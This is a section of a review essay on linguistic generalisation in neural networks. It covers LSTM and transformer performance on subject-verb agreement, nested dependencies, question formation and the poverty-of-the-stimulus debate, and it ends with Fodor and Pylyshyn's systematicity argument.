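In 2018 the evidence suggested that recurrence itself helped with agreement. *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2018) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the Wikipedia sentences and tuned over the same range of settings. The LSTMs were slightly but consistently more accurate, whether trained to predict the next word or the number of the verb. Their lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors.

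The result is surprising because a transformer can access the subject directly, however far back it is. Tran and colleagues suggest that the LSTM learns sentence structure better because it has to compress everything into one state, but they did not test that explanation. They also found that, on an artificial logic task, LSTMs trained on formulas with up to six operators did better than transformers on longer formulas.

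According to Marvin and Linzen, the transformer in this study made three times as many errors as the LSTM despite a somewhat better perplexity. The study's final version gives a more cautious account of the size of the gap in errors, and it reports a better perplexity for the LSTM (67.06) than for the transformer (69.14).

*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* reports that BERT, a large pretrained transformer, did well on such tests, although Goldberg had expected a transformer to do badly. BERT was right on 96% to 97% of the Wikipedia sentences, whether they had one attractor or four. On English sentences with random words, the two versions of BERT scored 83% and 80%, against 74% for the LSTM. When an object relative clause separated the subject from its verb, they scored 89% and 85%, against 50% for Marvin and Linzen's LSTM.

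These figures do not compare the two designs fairly, because BERT had learned from more text, including Wikipedia, and reads the words on both sides of the missing verb. Goldberg left out "is" and "are" from the Wikipedia and random-word tests because the words after them can reveal whether the verb is singular or plural. Still, the results show that a network can do well on all three tests without recurrence. The advantage Tran and colleagues found therefore seems to apply to networks of a certain size and training, not to recurrent networks in general.

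### Agreement tests in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on agreement uses transformers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) collected BLiMP results in which median accuracy was above 85% for every category of agreement, but below 75% for several phenomena that depend more on meaning. However, 77% of the agreement results came from a single study, and a median for a whole category does not show accuracy on sentences with several attractors.

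*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, still includes the older test sentences from Linzen and colleagues and Gulordava and colleagues. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) describes how researchers have also extended the paired-sentence method to many more languages, with pairs that test, for example, verb agreement in Basque and noun-class agreement in Swahili.

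This work uses recurrent networks less than transformers. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) lists a two-layer LSTM with 38 million parameters beside a transformer of similar size, but describes variants of BERT as the standard choice and notes a growing use of GPT-style models. There seems to be much less evidence on agreement than on counting and state tracking for Mamba, xLSTM and the other linear recurrent networks. Their results on artificial tasks do not show how well they would make verbs agree with the right noun.

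## What happens when agreements are nested inside one another?

In "The keys that the man holds are red", one agreement ("man holds") is nested inside another ("keys are"). This sentence is fairly easy because the inner subject is right next to its verb. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) used a harder version, "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", in which three words separate the inner subject from its verb.

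From "man" to "holds", the network has to keep track of two numbers at once, and at least one other noun separates each subject from its verb. Any of the three nouns can be singular or plural, so the sentence has eight versions. In the table, the letters give the number of each noun in order, and the last two columns show which inner verb two simple rules would choose:

| Nouns | Correct sentence | Agree with the first noun | Agree with the nearest noun |
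|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | The key that the man near the cabinet holds is red | holds | holds |
| SSP | The key that the man near the cabinets holds is red | holds | hold (wrong) |
| SPS | The key that the men near the cabinet hold is red | holds (wrong) | holds (wrong) |
| SPP | The key that the men near the cabinets hold is red | holds (wrong) | hold |
| PSS | The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red | hold (wrong) | holds |
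| PSP | The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red | hold (wrong) | hold (wrong) |
| PPS | The keys that the men near the cabinet hold are red | hold | holds (wrong) |
| PPP | The keys that the men near the cabinets hold are red | hold | hold |

Each rule gets the inner verb right in four of the eight versions, which is no better than guessing. In SPS and PSP both rules are wrong, so a network that relies on some mixture of them will do worse than guessing there. The outer verb is a weaker test because its subject always comes first, so a network that remembered only the first noun would get it right every time.

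### Two units that store number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for where an LSTM stores the subject's number. They used Gulordava and colleagues' English network, which has two layers of 650 units. They fixed each unit's activation at zero in turn, and each time tested the network on simple sentences, with 600 examples of each number combination.

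Two units, numbers 988 and 776, mattered far more than any others. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%:

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |
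| Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues | 93.9% | – | 75.3% |

Lakretz and colleagues call unit 988 the singular unit and unit 776 the plural unit because removing either one seriously impaired verb agreement only when the subject had the matching number.

Both units hold a number much as the LSTM counter holds its value. When the subject arrives, the input gate opens and the cell stores the number. The input gate then closes almost completely and the forget gate stays near 1, so "cars" in the second sentence cannot overwrite the singular of "boy". Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and the unit's outgoing weights favour one set of verb forms over the other.

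These gates need a signal when the subject's verb is still to come. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model to predict from the network's activity how many phrases were open at each word. They chose test sentences in which this depth did not simply increase with the word's position. The regression model relied heavily on a small group of units. One of them, unit 1150, stayed active from the main subject to the main verb, even when other nouns and verbs came in between, and its activity dropped sharply afterwards.

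Unit 1150 also had unusually strong connections to the two number units. Its weights to their forget gates were 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average, and its weights to their input gates were 16 and 7 below. So while unit 1150 is active, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number.

Neither number unit was necessary for "The boy greets" because other units also carry number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these, which switch to the number of each new noun. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than removing random groups of the same size.

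The network therefore does more than agree with the nearest noun. It has a separate store for the main subject's number, and a unit that follows sentence structure helps control that store. When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units usually still held the right number, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect interference from the short-range units. They noticed this pattern informally and did not test it.

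### Why the inner verb should fail

Such a small store is enough for one agreement but causes trouble with two. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, set out the reasoning. In outline, this is what the two kinds of unit should hold while the network reads the PSP version, "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red":

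| After reading | Long-range units | Short-range units | Verb needed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | plural | plural | |
| man | plural | singular | |
| cabinets | plural | plural | holds (singular) |
| holds | plural | | are (plural) |

When "man" arrives, the long-range units are still storing the plural of "keys", so only the short-range units store the singular of "man". The plural of "cabinets" then replaces that singular. Both kinds of unit therefore indicate a plural before the inner verb, and the expected error is "hold" instead of "holds". The network should still get the outer verb right, although that verb is further from its subject.

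The network could not solve the problem by switching on both number units at once. The active units would show that one subject is singular and the other plural, but not which subject's verb comes first. Two bracket counters lose the order of the brackets in the same way. The two number units also tend to suppress each other through their connections.

The prediction applies only when two long-range agreements overlap. In "The boy says that the farmer near the fathers watches", the network has already processed "boy" and its verb "says" when it reaches "farmer", so it can reuse the store. In "The son that the boy observes avoids", the inner subject "boy" is next to its verb "observes", so the short-range units may be enough for that agreement.

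### The same test for networks and people

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested an LSTM and native speakers on four constructions. Each had two agreements, which were either successive or nested, and the second was either short or long. They ran the tests in Italian, partly because the Italian network handled nested sentences better than the English one. English also has an imbalance between verb forms, because the plural of most verbs is the same as the infinitive and therefore much more common than the singular.

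The researchers first checked that the mechanism was not limited to one English network. In 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their starting weights, they removed the most important units one after another. For sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals. It fell to about 10% after more removals, so the damaged networks nearly always chose the singular verb. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit stored grammatical number in the same way as the English units, though seven of those units used positive values for plural and negative values for singular instead of specialising in one number. A similarly small group of units stored grammatical gender.

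The network's results on the four constructions largely matched the prediction. It made almost no errors on successive agreements. In nested sentences, it did better than chance on the outer verb and on the short inner agreement, though it made many errors on the short inner agreement. On the long inner agreement, it did worse than chance when the two subjects differed in number, because it usually gave the verb the number of the main subject.

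The human participants were 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Each read 540 sentences, one word every half second, over two sessions. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had one verb in the wrong number, and the rest contained other kinds of error or served as controls for them. Failing to notice an agreement error counted as a mistake by the participant.

Like the network, the students made few errors on successive agreements. In nested sentences, a mismatch between the two subjects caused more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. Distance cannot explain this, since the outer verb is always further from its subject. The results differed from the network's in two ways:

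- On the long inner agreement, the students did better than chance, but only just (p = 0.028).
- They made somewhat more errors when the inner agreement was long than when it was short, but the extra cost of mismatched subjects was not significantly larger. For the network it was.

The first difference may partly reflect how the students and the network were tested. The students' error rate came only from sentences that contained a mistake, so a student who tended to accept hard-to-follow sentences would miss many mistakes without being confused about number. This tendency could not affect the network's error rate, because its test required a choice between two verb forms.

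Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network does not process nested sentences recursively. They suggest, however, that the network may differ from people only in degree, since it can keep track of one long agreement but fails on two, while people can keep track of two but would fail on three. They doubt that a lack of data explains the network's failure. Its training text had about 80 million words, while they estimate children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years.

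The 2021 experiment with "keys", "man" and "cabinet" repeated the test in English and added four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. On the long inner agreement, the LSTM did worse than chance in both PSP and SPS, the two versions in which both simple rules fail. The GPT-2 models did worse than chance only in PSP, although they had made almost no errors on the inner verb before the three extra words were added. All the networks tended to make more errors when the correct verb was singular. A general preference for plural forms would add errors in PSP and reduce them in SPS, which could explain why GPT-2 failed only in PSP.

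The GPT-2 result also weakens one argument for the two-unit explanation. GPT-2 is a transformer, so it has no LSTM gates and can attend to every earlier noun, yet it failed on the same verb. Failure on the inner verb is therefore not enough to show that a network has run out of number units. For the LSTM, the evidence is that failure together with the removal experiments.

### Deeper nesting in an artificial language

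Sentences with two long overlapping agreements are rare in ordinary text, so perhaps an LSTM has little reason to learn how to handle them. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, tested this with an artificial language in which nesting was common. Its sentences contained nouns and verbs that had to agree, plus filler symbols without number. A sentence nested three deep has this order:

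noun 1, noun 2, noun 3, verb 3, verb 2, verb 1

One probability in the grammar controlled how often the sentences nested, and another controlled how much filler they contained. The researchers could therefore vary depth and distance separately, which is difficult with real text. They made nine training sets of a million symbols each and compared six kinds of recurrent network, including the simple recurrent network, the LSTM, the GRU and two networks with an added stack. The tests went up to ten levels of nesting, with up to 32 filler symbols between one noun or verb and the next.

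All six kinds of network handled longer distances than those in training, at least when the nesting was shallow. With a single subject and verb, one LSTM trained on at most 16 filler symbols in a row handled 32 in the test. But no network reliably handled deeper nesting. An LSTM with an added stack was almost perfect within the training range but failed on deeper sentences. Similar networks had done very well on longer Dyck-2 strings, but that test did not separate length from depth.

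The errors on deep sentences were spread unevenly. In most cases the LSTMs did well on the first verb or first few, which belong to the innermost nouns. In sentences more than five levels deep, the LSTM trained on the deepest and longest sentences also did well on the last verb, which belongs to the first noun, but did poorly on the verbs in between. Both stack networks showed the same pattern.

If the network used a single recursive rule, such as keeping the nouns' numbers on a stack, it would treat every level of nesting alike. If the stack were noisy, errors should increase steadily from the innermost pair to the outermost, whose number has to be stored the longest. Instead, the outermost pair was among the easiest. One would expect this if the network used two separate methods, one that keeps the first noun's number and another that keeps the numbers of the latest nouns.

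The pattern alone does not prove this, because people recalling a list also tend to remember its beginning and end best, and a single imperfect memory might produce both effects. The removal experiments give additional support. When Lakretz and colleagues removed units one at a time from an LSTM, no single removal seriously affected the innermost verb, but removing unit 23 reduced accuracy on several of the other verbs to about chance when their subjects were singular.

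Unit 23 also shows that a single unit can hold more than one noun's number. In sentences nested three deep, its activity encoded all three nouns' numbers at different scales, with the latest noun making the largest difference and the earlier ones making smaller differences within it. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof packs a stack into a fraction in a similar way, and both schemes are fragile because a little noise can erase the smallest differences. When each gap contained 12 filler symbols instead of two, the unit lost the first noun's number even at depth two. Training on nested sentences gave the LSTM more capacity than it would get from ordinary text, but not a method that works at any depth.

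### Where network and human errors differ

A system can make as many errors as people do without making the same ones. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, compared errors on two kinds of sentence opening:

- The demo tape from the popular rock singers
- The demo tape that promoted the rock singers

In both openings, the verb can wrongly agree with "singers" instead of "tape". "Singers" is in a prepositional phrase in the first and a relative clause in the second. Linzen and Leonard recruited 384 people to read such openings and choose between "is" and "are". They gave the same openings to 40 LSTMs that they had trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Half of these networks had 50 units and half had 1,000.

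People and networks both made more errors when the second noun differed in number from the subject, especially when the subject was singular and the second noun plural. But the networks made many more errors after relative clauses than after prepositional phrases, while people made slightly fewer. In the networks' worst condition, the larger ones were wrong 24% of the time and the smaller ones 30%. People were wrong 22.6% of the time when a singular subject was followed by a relative clause with a plural noun, so an overall error rate on relative clauses could have hidden the difference. The networks did better than people after prepositional phrases.

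Linzen and Leonard expected that people in a hurry might use simpler strategies and make errors more like the networks'. They therefore gave some participants unlimited time to answer and others only a second and a half. Time pressure raised the error rate a little but did not change the pattern of errors.

A second experiment, with 144 people, used openings such as "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". People made errors when "worms" was plural, but a plural "trees" made no significant difference. The networks made more errors when both nouns were plural than when only "worms" was. When Linzen and Leonard reversed the order of the two modifiers, as in "The bird near the trees that eats the worms", the networks' error rate more than doubled.

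This is probably because the networks had learned to expect short relative clauses. To test this, Linzen and Leonard lengthened the clause in "The lion that the tigers ate", first to "the hungry tigers" and then to "the extremely hungry tigers". A verb that comes right after "tigers" must agree with it, but as the clause grew longer, the networks increasingly chose a verb that agreed with "lion", as though the clause had already ended. After "ate", the next verb must agree with "lion", and here the longer clause made the networks more accurate. An extra adjective or adverb does not change which noun is the subject, so these networks were relying on length instead of identifying where the clause ended.

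These LSTMs learned from singular and plural labels, unlike the language models in the nested tests. They may have learned a different shortcut, so the length effect may not carry over to networks trained to predict the next word.

### How well do people do on nested sentences?

People have serious trouble with deeper nesting. Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, contrast two sentences with much the same meaning:

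- The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away.
- The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away.

The first sentence is easy to understand. Studies of sentences like the second have found that people read them with the intonation of a word list, have trouble paraphrasing them and judge them ungrammatical. Training helps only a little. Christiansen and Chater cite counts showing that such sentences are almost absent from speech in seven European languages.

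They argue from this that people learn to process nested sentences through experience with particular constructions, and only up to a limited depth. They reject the usual account, in which people know an unlimited recursive rule but lack the memory to use it. They believe a model of human language should match people's limits as well as their successes, so a network that could handle ten levels of nesting would be a worse model than one that could not.

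Some simple recurrent networks have difficulty with the same sentences as people do. In German, nested verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns, while a comparable Dutch construction has nouns and verbs in the same order. Bach and colleagues found that speakers of the two languages had about equal difficulty with one level of embedding, but that the German order was harder at two levels. Christiansen and MacDonald trained networks on artificial versions of both orders and found the same pattern in the networks' prediction errors. An earlier model, in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999), also reproduced the relative difficulty of these constructions. The match is only in the order of difficulty, and Christiansen and MacDonald averaged the networks' errors over just ten new sentences, so it cannot show that the sentences are hard for people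 and networks for the same reason.

English speakers show a similar weakness in the middle. They often accept "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", although the nurse has no verb. The missing verb is the middle one, as Lakretz and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper. But other theories, such as the dependency locality theory, also predict trouble there. That theory calculates difficulty from the number of new people, things and events between the words that a reader has to connect. In the sentence about the dog, the difficulty is 3 at "bit", 7 at "chased" and 5 at "ran", so the theory predicts, without any assumption about number units, that the middle verb is the hardest.

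Practice also complicates the comparison. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) discusses Andrew Lampinen's objection that a fair test has to give people and models the same instructions and practice. Even with training, people in these experiments seem to be near chance when they first meet the hardest structures. In the Milan experiment, the students did 40 practice sentences at the start of each session and learned after every sentence whether their answer was right. The network got no such practice or feedback. An LSTM like this one cannot follow instructions, but the researchers could have trained it further on the practice sentences. The students were only just above chance even with this help, so the claim that people succeed where the network fails depends heavily on the help they got.

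If people cannot reliably match nouns and verbs across two or three levels of nesting, a network's low score at that depth does not show that it lacks an ability people use when they read. The shared failure also does not show that people and networks use the same method, since they can fail at the same depth for different reasons.

Human limits do not excuse errors on sentences that people handle well. Linzen and Leonard's networks had much more trouble with a single relative clause than with a prepositional phrase, while people did not, and one or two extra words inside the clause changed which noun the networks used for agreement. Human limits are also a weak defence of the networks trained on the artificial language. Those networks were trained on a million symbols, and in some of the training sets much of this material was nested sentences, but they still failed on deeper nesting. A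 rule that was the same at every level would have needed more memory for the deeper sentences but no further learning.

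## When the data fit two rules, do recurrent networks choose the hierarchical one?

An agreement error on a deeply nested sentence can come from a wrong rule or from too little memory to apply the right one. To find out which rule a network learns, researchers train it on examples that fit both a linear and a hierarchical rule, then test it on short sentences where the two rules give different answers. The best-known version of this test uses English questions.

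"My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" A learner who knows only sentences like this could adopt either of two rules:

- Linear: move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can" or "does") to the front.
- Hierarchical: move the main clause's auxiliary to the front.

The two rules produce different questions from the sentence "My walrus that will eat can giggle." The hierarchical rule gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" and the linear rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"

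Noam Chomsky argued that children may never hear questions of this kind, yet all of them learn the hierarchical rule, so they must have an innate constraint that rules out linear rules. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and some dispute how rare the examples that distinguish the two rules are. A recurrent network has no such constraint, and an experimenter can control every sentence it trains on. If it learns the hierarchical rule anyway, the constraint is unnecessary for this task, although people might still have one.

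### Two small fragments of English

For *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) generated 120,000 training sentences from a vocabulary of 66 words. A final symbol indicated whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. The networks had to copy sentences with a relative clause on the subject but never had to turn them into questions, so the training data didn't show which auxiliary to move in these sentences.

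McCoy and colleagues tested simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. Each network had an encoder, which read the sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the output. They tested each architecture with and without attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's states from every step instead of only the last one. They trained 100 networks of each of these six types on each of two fragments of English, 1,200 in all.

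One fragment used "can", "could", "will" and "would", which have the same form for singular and plural subjects. The other used "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't", which agree with their subjects and so give a cue to the sentence's structure. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks", "do" agrees with "walruses" and not with the nearer "newt". McCoy and colleagues tested this fragment only on sentences in which both auxiliaries agreed with the main subject, so the networks could not use agreement to identify which auxiliary to move.

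All the network types except the simple recurrent network without attention got over 94% of ordinary test sentences exactly right. On the withheld questions, even the best type got only about 13% completely right. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored the first word, which shows which auxiliary the network moved:

- GRUs with attention strongly preferred the main clause's auxiliary.
- GRUs without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly every time.
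- Most LSTMs, with or without attention, also chose the first auxiliary nearly every time.
- Simple recurrent networks had little preference and often produced an auxiliary that was not in the sentence.

All six types chose the main clause's auxiliary significantly more often when they trained on the fragment with agreement.

A simple classifier could identify the main clause's auxiliary from the encoder's final state in the LSTMs and in both types of GRU. The networks that followed the linear rule therefore had the information they needed to follow the hierarchical one, so a loss of that information does not explain why the LSTMs chose the wrong auxiliary.

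Scoring only the first word of the output also makes the GRUs with attention look better than they were. In 24% of their outputs, they moved the second auxiliary to the front but deleted the first, turning "his newt who can giggle could swim" into "could his newt who giggle could swim". The hierarchical rule cannot produce this error, and it never appeared in a 1987 study of children's questions. In another 21%, the networks moved the second auxiliary to the front but deleted neither, which children often do too. They correctly moved the second auxiliary and deleted the original in only 3% of outputs.

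### Which parts of the network matter?

In their 2020 study, McCoy and colleagues compared two kinds of attention. With location-based attention, the kind in the 2018 networks, the decoder picks positions in the input without using what is stored there. With content-based attention, it also uses the stored states. The table gives the median percentage of withheld questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary, over 100 random starts:

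| Network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | – | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The simple recurrent network without attention did not learn the training task, so its results don't show which rule it tends to follow. How often the GRU followed the hierarchical rule depended on the kind of attention it used, although neither kind has an obvious connection to sentence structure.

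Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs may come from counting. A network needs to track word positions to find the first auxiliary, and an LSTM's unbounded memory cell makes counting easy. McCoy and colleagues changed the LSTM so that the weights on its old cell value and its new input added up to 1, as in a GRU. With location-based attention, its score rose from 5% to 43%. When they removed the same restriction from the GRU, its score fell from 78% to 54%. The unbounded cell that helps an LSTM with a^n b^n may therefore make it less likely to adopt the hierarchical rule. But this cannot be the only factor, because the ordinary GRU without attention has a bounded state and still almost always followed the linear rule.

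A general preference for hierarchical rules should also show up in other tasks. McCoy and colleagues tested this with the tense task described earlier, in which "my zebra by the yaks swam" has to become "my zebra by the yaks swims". Every ordinary recurrent network that learned the training sentences, including the GRU and the simple recurrent network that had done well on questions, made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Median scores for the hierarchical rule were 0% to 4%. The two networks' success on questions therefore did not come from a general preference for hierarchical rules, which weakens the more hopeful conclusion of the 2018 study.

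### Supplying the tree

McCoy and colleagues also tested networks designed around hierarchical structure. One of these, the ON-LSTM, updates its memory cell in a stack-like order, which is meant to make it discover phrases by itself. It chose the hierarchical rule only 5% of the time on both tasks.

A GRU did far better when both its encoder and its decoder followed the correct tree of phrases. It chose the right auxiliary in 99% of questions and the right verb form in 94% of tense sentences. It also got 69% of the withheld questions completely right, while every other network in the study was close to zero. When only the encoder followed the tree, the GRU chose the right auxiliary in just 13% of questions.

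Further experiments separated the tree's information from its effect on the computation:

- An ordinary GRU that received the correct phrases as brackets in the text scored 35% on questions and 0% on tense.
- A tree network that used the wrong trees, which always branched to the right, scored 5% and 7%.
- A tree network trained on examples that clearly supported the linear rule learned that rule perfectly on questions.

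The last result shows that the tree did not force the network to generalise hierarchically. The high scores required both the correct tree and a computation that follows it. But the decoder also used the tree of the finished question, so the network received the structure of its answer as well as that of the input.

### The same training, different rules

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. When only the seed changed, the question-task scores of the simple recurrent network with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90%. In the 2018 study, most LSTMs with attention scored low, but one was nearly perfect.

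The data and architecture were the same for every seed, so they cannot explain this variation. The exceptional LSTM chose the right auxiliary, so the others did not fail because the architecture lacked capacity. Both rules fit the training examples and the training objective does little to favour either, so small differences at the start can decide which one a network adopts. Meta-learning uses this sensitivity by choosing the starting weights deliberately, as described earlier for counting.

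Saying that an architecture "prefers" a rule is a claim about how often its networks adopt it, so researchers need many runs to support it. A median also doesn't show how individual networks behave. A score of 64% could come from networks that all switch between the rules or from a mix of networks that each follow one rule consistently. Children, by contrast, reliably learn the same rule even though they hear different sentences.

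### English with its words rearranged

The networks' choices may also depend on English word order. In *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) rearranged the subjects, verbs and objects in a corpus of newspaper sentences. In subject–object–verb order, for example, "the man eats the apples" becomes "the man the apples eats". They removed one verb from each sentence and trained LSTMs to predict, from the words on both sides of the gap, whether the missing verb's subject and object were singular or plural.

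| Word order | Sentences with an attractor for the subject | Subject accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object | 13.2% | 95.4% |
| Subject–object–verb | 78.1% | 90.6% |
| Verb–object–subject | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| Verb–subject–object | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Object–subject–verb | 14.8% | 93.6% |
| Object–verb–subject | 8.1% | 95.7% |

The LSTMs did worst in the two orders that put the object between the subject and the verb. To test whether they had a built-in preference for the nearest noun, Ravfogel and colleagues retrained them on these two orders using only sentences without a direct object. In subject–object–verb order, these sentences fit two rules: the subject is the first of the verb's main nouns, or it is the one closest to the verb.

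When the test then included objects that differed in number from the subject, accuracy was 60.3% for subject–object–verb order and 48.3% for verb–object–subject. With objects of the same number, it was 92.8% and 94.0%, so the unfamiliar sentence type alone does not explain the errors. Ravfogel and colleagues consider this strong evidence of a bias towards recent words. But a network that always agreed with the object would have scored close to zero on the opposite-number sentences. The results suggest that the object often misled the LSTMs, but that they followed neither rule consistently.

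The networks made fewer errors when the intervening nouns belonged to the subject phrase. On sentences such as "the gap between winners and losers will grow", they scored 79.2% and 83.1%. They could therefore distinguish, to some extent, between a noun inside a phrase and one of the verb's own arguments.

Clear markers on the nouns removed most of the difficulty. When word order varied at random from sentence to sentence, subject accuracy was 88.6%. It rose to 99.2% when Ravfogel and colleagues added endings that showed each noun's role (subject or object) and number, and to 96.0% with endings that showed only number.

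Their altered languages kept many features of English, including word order within noun phrases. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) uses fully artificial languages, so the experimenter can control these features too.

### Training only on hard sentences

If networks learn shortcuts because most sentences are easy, removing the easy ones might force them to learn the real rule. Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal (2020) tried this in *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well?* They took two sets of 97,842 sentences from the Wikipedia corpus of Linzen and colleagues. One set had the natural mix, in which 93% of sentences have no attractor, and the other had only sentences with at least one.

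They trained some LSTMs as language models and others to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table gives their accuracy by the number of attractors in the test sentence:

| LSTM | Training sentences | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Natural mix | 98% | 91% | 84% | 78% |
| Language model | Hard only | 89% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Classifier | Natural mix | 97% | 93% | 87% | 82% |
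| Classifier | Hard only | 60% | 98% | 96% | 97% |

The classifier trained on hard sentences was almost perfect on those but not far above chance on easy ones. A network that had learned to find the subject should do at least as well without an attractor. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned a subtler shortcut than disagreeing with the nearest noun, though they do not identify it. Over 30% of the nouns between subject and verb in its training data had the same number as the subject, which rules out the simpler rule.

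The language model's drop was much smaller. This may be because a language model learns to predict every word, including other verbs in the same sentence, some of which may have had easy agreement. The classifier learned only to judge whether the whole sentence was grammatical.

The ON-LSTM did little better on easy sentences, scoring 90% as a language model and 64% as a classifier. When Bansal and colleagues compared the hidden states of all their networks, the networks grouped more clearly by training set than by architecture. For agreement, then, the choice of training sentences affected the results more than the ON-LSTM's built-in structure did.

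### Built in, or learned from the right experience?

McCoy and colleagues concluded from their 2020 results that human-like generalisation may require built-in structure, at least when a network learns from text alone. Children are not given correct parse trees, however, so later researchers looked for networks that could find the structure themselves.

Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, tested a transformer that groups words into larger phrases at each successive layer. After training on text, it kept relative clauses together in only about 5% of the sentences that tested this. It also did no better than an ordinary transformer when its training examples of agreement fit both rules (F1 scores of 66.1 and 67.4). A network that always used the linear rule would have got every test sentence wrong, so both models followed the hierarchical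 rule some of the time. As with the ON-LSTM, an architecture that could form phrases did not ensure that the network formed useful ones.

A stack had more success, but in a transformer rather than a recurrent network. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, used a stack that keeps many possible sequences of push and pop actions open at once, each with its own weight. A transformer with this stack gave the correct withheld question an average probability of 32%, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary transformer. But it slightly favoured the linear rule on a version of the tense task, so it does not meet the standard of a consistent preference across tasks.

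DuSell and Cotterell's simple recurrent networks and LSTMs did not master the ordinary test sentences, and adding a stack did not solve this. They think a fixed-size hidden state makes it hard to copy a sentence accurately. The hidden state cannot be the whole explanation, because the LSTM without attention in the 2020 study got 94% of ordinary test sentences right. That LSTM had separate networks for reading and writing and roughly a million recurrent weights, while DuSell and Cotterell's models had about 200,000 weights in total. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about which rule a recurrent network would follow once it had learned the task.

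Other researchers have studied the effect of the training objective or the length of training. In DuSell and Cotterell's comparison of earlier work, transformers trained by Murty and colleagues (2023) chose the right auxiliary about 34% of the time after ordinary training and 92% when training continued long after the validation score levelled off. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) obtained about 75% with long training and a language-modelling objective. McCoy and colleagues stopped training their recurrent networks after three evaluations without improvement, so their results don't show whether longer training would have changed the rule those networks used.

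The remaining possibility is that the preference comes from the data. Mueller and Linzen (*How to Plant Trees in Language Models*, 2023) studied which features of pretraining (earlier training on general text) make transformers favour hierarchical rules. According to Ginn, they found that starting with simple language, such as speech to children, helps. Ginn's own experiments showed no consistent benefit from pretraining.

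*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) isolates the effect of data more directly. It trains language models on pairs of equal-sized Wikipedia corpora in English, German, Russian and Japanese. One corpus in each pair leaves out the sentences that an automatic parser identifies as supporting only the hierarchical rule. To the extent that the parser is accurate, any consistent difference between the paired models should come from those sentences.

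Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test that includes LSTMs, in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. They trained LSTMs, transformers and simpler statistical models on 10 to 100 million words, and the smaller training sets were mostly transcribed speech. They then tested the models on question formation and three other parts of English grammar for which children seem to get little direct evidence. The neural networks did better than chance after only 10 million words, but improved more slowly than children with more text.

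The test pairs a correct question with an incorrect one, so a network can pass without being able to form the question itself. Yang and colleagues also added three kinds of built-in preference, two specific to language and one general. These improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four phenomena in the test.

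## Does failure on these tests show that neural networks are not systematic?

When copies of the same network learn different rules from the same sentences, their design cannot determine which rule they learn. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a related complaint in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They accepted that a neural network might behave systematically, but argued that nothing in its design explains why all human minds do. Test scores, good or bad, therefore bear on their argument only indirectly.

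### The 1988 argument

Native speakers of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book may know one sentence and not the other, since each entry is separate. From this contrast, Fodor and Pylyshyn argue as follows:

1. People's abilities are systematic, in thought as well as in language.
2. A symbolic system explains this. If it forms sentences from a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, it can form both sentences.
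3. A neural network need not work this way. One node could stand for the whole thought that John loves the girl, and a network with that node need not have one for the girl loving John.
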